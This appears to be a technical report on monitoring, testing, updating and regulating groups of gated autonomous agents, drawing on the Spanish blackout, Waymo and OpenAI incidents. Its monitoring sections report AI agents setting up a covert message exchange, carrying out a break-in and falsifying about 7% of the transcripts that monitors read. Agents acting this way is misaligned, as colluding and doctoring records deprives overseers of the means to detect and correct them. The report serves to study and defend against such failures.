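Staggered thresholds keep gates from all triggering at the same point. Suppose five power plants share a line, and each disconnection raises its voltage by 1 kilovolt. If every plant's threshold is 440 kilovolts, all five disconnect when the voltage reaches 440. If the thresholds are 440, 442, 444, 446 and 448, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 441, which is below the second threshold, so the cascade stops.

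Staggered thresholds work only if the steps between them are larger than the effect of each disconnection. If every disconnection added 3 kilovolts, the first would raise the voltage to 443 kilovolts, enough to trigger the second, and all five plants would disconnect. The last plant also needs equipment that can withstand 448 kilovolts, while the first loses its income every time the voltage is high. Alternatively, the plants can stagger their delays. The voltage may recover while a plant waits a second, but the plant is exposed to the high voltage in the meantime.

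The panel's main recommendation changes what plants do before their gates trigger. Instead of absorbing reactive power in proportion to output, a plant would absorb more when the voltage rises and less when it falls. Each plant can measure the voltage at its own connection, so it can support the group without exchanging messages. The panel says this is possible with existing technology, but it requires new settings at many plants. In Spain, it also requires rules with financial consequences for plants that don't comply, because several conventional power stations were already failing to provide the expected voltage support.

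### Monitoring the group

A monitor can detect a problem across the group without modeling every agent. Waymo's new alert counts requests about dark signals and triggers when the number jumps. If such an alert stopped the surge in the earlier example after two minutes, the reviewers would be 80 requests behind and would catch up in 16 minutes instead of two hours. Spain's grid operators had no comparable view of small solar installations, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

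Monitoring communication takes more computing power. OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of every tool-using agent in training and testing if its model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is using much more computing power to do this. Reading only a sample of agents would take less but would detect problems later. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of its first message. A monitor that read one agent in a hundred would have had about a 40% chance of including at least one of those 50. By the time 1,200 had joined, it would almost certainly have included several.

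Agents may also alter the records that a monitor reads. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. So a monitor should also use evidence the agents can't edit, such as network traffic recorded elsewhere or, for machines, a meter on the power supply.

A person has to judge every alert, which creates another review queue. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of 20,000 agents a day, staff get 20 false alerts, which take ten hours to review at half an hour each. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This prevents the activity from continuing just because staff are behind on reviews, but one faulty monitor could then pause a large amount of harmless work at once.

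A response within half an hour would have been soon enough at OpenAI, where the warning signs appeared more than a day before the break-in. It would also have helped in San Francisco, but not much if the alert had come late. In Spain, the last link to France was lost 27 seconds after the Granada disconnection, so only an automatic response could have helped. The panel wants the grid's defences to detect and respond to rapid voltage changes.

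### Stopping part of a group

Once a monitor has found a problem, stopping every agent at once may cause the same problem again. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Ordering them all to stop where they were would have blocked more streets. Waymo also let passengers finish trips in progress, which kept some cars on the road longer.

A partial shutdown also has to remove the cause. OpenAI's security team noticed trouble with the shared installation service in early July, before the attack, and rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to erase an earlier set of messages between agents, which the team hadn't recognized as important. OpenAI then resumed the tests with the same kinds of models and the same unsolvable tasks, and by 8 July agents had set up a new message exchange. After the attack, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models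 and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says significantly set back its research.

The effect of a shutdown depends on its boundary as well as its size. When a grid operator cuts off a district to reduce demand, it also cuts off the district's rooftop solar, and the grid may lose more power than it saves. The panel therefore recommends checking which way power is flowing before disconnecting a district. An operator of robots would similarly need to know, for example, whether the group it is about to stop is holding a load for another group or keeping a door open.

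Restarting a grid can also trigger many gates at once. Several attempts to rebuild the Spanish grid from small local networks failed, and engineers had to restore those regions from their neighbours. One difficulty was solar generation that the engineers couldn't control. If many solar panels reconnect to a small network as soon as it has power, they can make it collapse again, so the expert panel wants clear rules for when solar generation may reconnect.

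## Testing, certifying and updating a group of gated agents

A Spanish solar plant could have passed every test of its overvoltage protection and still have contributed to the blackout, because the danger came from many plants disconnecting at similar voltages. Testing the whole group can reveal such a danger when testing one machine at a time can't, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to try them all.

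### How fast the combinations grow

Twelve agents form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. If each agent has five modes, such as driving, lifting, waiting, charging and braking, all twelve together have 5¹² combinations, or about 244 million. Testing each combination once, at one second per test, would take nearly eight years. These combinations don't include differences in position, speed, load or message timing.

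Testers can cover the small combinations much faster, because each run of the whole group tests one combination of modes for each of the 66 pairs. There are 66 × 25 = 1,650 pairwise combinations, and a few dozen well-chosen runs can probably include them all. The 27,500 three-way combinations need at least 125 runs. These runs would find two robots that block each other whenever one is charging and the other is lifting. They could miss a power supply that can support five lifting arms but not six, because no pair or group of three causes that failure.

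### Proof, search, fault injection and monitoring

Suppose a warehouse operator wants evidence that its robots won't collide. A formal proof can cover every state of a model. It might show that no two robots collide as long as position reports are at most 0.2 seconds old and every robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more. The proof doesn't apply if a report is 0.4 seconds old.

In fault injection, testers deliberately delay reports, weaken a brake or switch off the fleet coordinator, and check whether the fallbacks still work. When testing a group, they should also give several robots the same fault at once, since a failed server or traffic light affects many machines.

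Scenario search helps with rules that are hard to prove, such as that every robot eventually arrives. A program varies the starting positions, routes and timing, and concentrates on the runs that came closest to failure. STCLocker searches for deadlocked vehicles in this way. Any failure the search finds is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

A runtime monitor checks the proof's assumptions during operation, for example by measuring how old the reports are and how well each robot brakes. Its limits have to match those in the proof. If the proof assumes that reports are at most 0.2 seconds old, but the monitor raises an alarm only at 0.5 seconds, then neither covers reports between those ages.

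### What a clean simulation record proves

If a collision has probability *p* in each episode and the episodes are independent, the probability of *n* episodes without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Ramaswamy and Wang ran 10,000 clean episodes for their robot cell, which puts the upper bound on the collision rate at about 3 in 10,000 per episode. A factory that runs 1,000 such episodes a day could therefore still have a collision every three or four days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million clean episodes. A single collision in 10,000 episodes would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

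Episodes are often less independent than they look. If 10,000 episodes use only 20 floor layouts, they provide little evidence about other layouts. Even if the episodes were certain to expose any dangerous layout they used, 20 clean layouts would be compatible with up to 14% of all layouts being dangerous. The record also becomes misleading if developers fix each collision and rerun the same episodes until no collisions remain, because they have then fitted the system to the test.

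The bound applies only to the conditions in the simulator. If the simulated floor is always dry, a million episodes without a failure give no bound for a wet floor.

### Measures that belong together

A gate that rejects every command records no collisions, so a report on a group of gates needs several measures from the same runs.

| Measure | What to count | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Broken joint rules, and the smallest safety margin | Harm, and how close the group came to it |
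| Needless refusals | Safe actions that a gate blocked | Safety gained by doing too little |
| Infeasible steps | Moments when a gate had no permitted action | Luck, or dependence on the fallback |
| Deadlocks | Runs in which agents stopped making progress | Robots that avoid collisions by standing still |
| Delay | Extra time per task, and the slowest decisions | Late answers that an average hides |
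| Load on reviewers | Requests at the busiest time, and the longest wait | Decisions the gates passed to people who couldn't keep up |

Infeasible steps are easy to leave out of a count because many of them end without a collision. In Sah and Keshavan's simulated fleets, filters with equal shares had no solution at about half of all steps. Needless refusals are the hardest to count because testers have to determine what would have happened if the gate had allowed the action. In a simulator, they can rerun the episode with the action allowed.

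Designers can usually improve one of these measures by letting another get worse. A wider safety distance reduces violations but causes more refusals and deadlocks. Escalating every doubtful case reduces both violations and refusals but overloads the reviewers. Reporting all six measures for each group size, with and without faults, makes these trade-offs visible.

### Who answers for a hazard that two makers create

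In a factory, the integrator, the company that combines the machines into one installation, is usually responsible for the combined system. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. The first treats a robot as partly completed machinery. The second, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers robots, tools, workpieces and other equipment that an integrator has combined into a cell. The second part also notes that users can take on other roles, so a factory that builds its own cell has the integrator's duties.

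The integrator has to assess the risks of the whole cell, reduce them, check that the protective measures work, and give the users instructions. The clauses on interaction cover operating modes in cells with several robots, simultaneous motion, neighbouring cells, and the span of control, which is the part of an installation that a given control affects. For example, if the emergency stop beside one arm stops only that arm, the other may still swing into the stopped arm. For the two arms on a 5-kilowatt supply, the integrator should therefore be responsible for the overload even if both makers supplied arms without faults.

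A companion standard, ISO 11161, applies to two or more interconnected machines that serve a common application. It covers the safety of the connections but not of the individual machines, which have their own standards. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery — Integrated manufacturing systems*, a seller's summary of the 2007 edition, lists rules for the span of control, restarts, emergency stops and the information that the integrator, user and suppliers must exchange. The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Integration of machinery into a system*, was a final draft in December 2025.

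Both standards assume that somebody planned the installation. None of the clause titles in the second part of ISO 10218 mentions machines that choose their own actions or negotiate with one another. That part also excludes service robots in places open to the public. The two delivery companies' robots are therefore outside its scope, and they have no integrator because nobody combined them.

### What European law requires, and from when

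The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole for a common purpose. Whoever supplies that assembly has a manufacturer's duties for all of it, including the risk assessment. The stop controls must also stop connected equipment if letting it keep running would be dangerous.

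Some of the new duties concern autonomy. A machine whose control system changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected area or detect people, animals and other obstacles. Another robot presumably counts as an obstacle, but detecting it doesn't determine which robot should give way.

The robot standard doesn't yet match this law. The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), includes a table that links its clauses to the old Directive. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows those clauses is presumed to meet the Directive's corresponding requirements. The same presumption under the new Regulation would need a new citation.

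The EU's AI Act adds duties such as risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness for high-risk AI systems. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A filter that solves a fixed formula may not count as AI under the Act. For AI inside machinery, some duties may apply to the maker through the Machinery Regulation instead.

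The AI Act addresses interaction more directly than machinery law does. Providers must make high-risk systems resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. After a system is on the market, its provider must monitor it and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. But each provider has these duties only for its own system. If two companies' robots merely meet on a pavement, neither law requires the companies to test them together or makes anyone responsible for the pair. An agreement between the companies, or a condition in a city's operating permit, could require joint testing and assign that responsibility.

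### How a better brake can make a pair unsafe

Suppose the two delivery vehicles that drive in line start with equally strong brakes, so the follower's gap of 6 metres is enough. An update then gives the leader stronger brakes. The leader performs better when tested alone because it stops sooner. But the follower now needs the 8.75 metres calculated earlier, and at 6 metres it will hit the leader if the leader brakes fully. The evidence for the follower's safety no longer holds, even though its own software hasn't changed.

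In a group of 12, updating one agent affects 11 of the 66 pairs and 55 of the 220 groups of three. Testers can keep the results for the other pairs and groups unless the update affects them indirectly, for instance by making the agent block an aisle. A statistical record for the whole group is harder to keep, because the old version took part in every episode.

The Machinery Regulation covers this only partly. Anyone who changes a machine physically or digitally in a way its manufacturer hadn't planned takes on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard, or increases a risk, and requires new protective measures. The Regulation also requires the machine to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. In the example, however, the leader's manufacturer planned the update and the follower's owner changed nothing, so it is unclear who would have to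 reassess the pair.

### Seven stages for a new version

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, treat each new version of a robot's skill as a candidate that has to earn its place. Their system makes four compatibility checks:

- Interface: can the robot's planner still call the skill correctly?
- Policy: do the existing safety rules cover everything the new version may do?
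- Behaviour: does it cause more retries, anomalies or near-violations than the old one?
- Recovery: can the robot still stop safely, use its fallback or return to the old version?

Their example is a grasping skill that succeeds more often after an update, but also grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. Every grasp stays below the force limit, so the ordinary gate allows them all. But anomalies rise from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version relied on the check that the update skips.

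The system first registers the candidate and runs the compatibility checks. It tests the candidate alone in a sandbox, then in shadow mode, where the candidate receives live inputs and proposes actions while the old version controls the robot. If the results are good enough, the candidate takes over. The system keeps monitoring the candidate's behaviour and, if it deteriorates, restores the old version.

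Qin and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm. Of 42 candidates, 24 had planted faults. The first checks blocked 18 of the faulty candidates and none of the 18 good ones, leaving six faulty candidates for later stages to catch. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the problems found before activation, including every case of unstable retrying, all of which the sandbox missed.

They then ran six rounds of updates with 15 random seeds. The table gives averages for the last round.

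| Measure | No updates | Immediate replacement | Staged updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

On these averages, staged updates kept only about a quarter of the benefit of upgrading (1.9 of 7.4 percentage points), although Qin and colleagues conclude that they keep most of it. The results varied so much between seeds that the true share is uncertain. The safety gain is clearer, but 15 runs without an unsafe activation are still compatible with one occurring in up to 18% of runs, and the researchers had designed the checks around the same four types of fault that they planted.

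A further test used separate rules for simulation, a real robot and a robot near people. The system blocked every faulty update but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones. (The paper labels these figures "false accepts", but the system accepted no faulty updates, and the researchers attribute the increase to stricter rules rejecting more candidates.)

When conditions changed after activation, the system restored the old version in about 80% of 240 attempts. The figure could be lower on a real robot, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, while a real arm may be holding a load or pressing against something.

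### Updating and rolling back a fleet

All of this concerns one robot, and Qin and colleagues leave coordinated updates across a fleet to future work. A fleet would need a fifth check to compare the new version with the assumptions built into the neighbouring robots' gates, and that check would have detected the leader's stronger brakes.

Shadow mode is also weaker in a group. Only the old version controls anything, so the other robots react to its movements, and testers can't see how they would react to the new version's. To find out, testers need a joint simulation or a small trial with real robots.

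The order of the updates matters too. In the example, the operator should make the follower keep a gap of 8.75 metres before giving the leader its stronger brakes, so that the pair is safe at every stage. A rollback must reverse this order, restoring the leader's old brakes first. If the operator returned the follower to its old gap while the leader kept the new brakes, the rollback would create the danger.

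A fixed update order also reduces testing. If each of 12 robots can run either the old or the new version, there are 4,096 possible combinations. If the operator always updates them in the same order, there are only 13, including the all-old and all-new fleets. The operator can then test each combination in advance and stop the update at any of them if something goes wrong.

### Patching the safety check itself

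*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes how to repair a faulty safety gate without retraining the agent it protects. The gate gives each proposed action a safety score and an estimate of how uncertain that score is. If the score is too uncertain, or a separate measure shows that people have audited too few cases of the same kind, the system blocks the action or escalates it.

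The repair process has separate roles, which people or programs can fill:

1. A red team looks for dangerous actions that the check rates as safe. It pays most attention to confident ratings, because an uncertain one would have triggered an escalation anyway.
2. A verification team compares each suspected fault with the written safety rules and confirms or rejects it.
3. A triage team groups related faults and puts the most serious first.
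4. A refinement team writes a small patch and tests that it doesn't break cases the check already handled correctly.
5. The operator releases the patch in stages, with a digital signature and a version number, and withdraws it if monitoring shows a problem.

Malomgré and Simoens tried this on a learned check that scored positions in a three-dimensional space. On a grid of 8,000 points, the check wrongly gave a noticeable reward to 4,927 points away from an expert's path. After 12 rounds of patches, none of these faults remained, and all 783 good points near the path kept their ratings. A simpler method with patches of fixed width hadn't finished after 25 rounds.

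The zero applies to the grid that the researchers used to find the faults. A fault could survive between the grid's points, or a patch could wrongly lower a good score there. A second grid, shifted by half a step, would have been a better test.

Their other demonstration used 15 fixed cases from a simulated medical message service. At first the system allowed 6 replies and escalated 9 to people. After two updates, it allowed 9, blocked 6 and escalated none. Patches can therefore reduce reviewers' workload, but new kinds of messages would need escalation again. Malomgré and Simoens present both demonstrations as evidence that the process runs and do not claim that it is safe enough for real use.

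When a fleet shares one safety check, a patch to that check can affect every robot at once, whether it corrects a fault or introduces one. Even a small code change can have wide effects. For example, if a patch stops robots from entering a wet area, the first robot to refuse may halt in a corridor that another robot needs for its fallback. The test in step 4 therefore has to cover cases involving several robots as well as the single actions that the patch was meant to correct.
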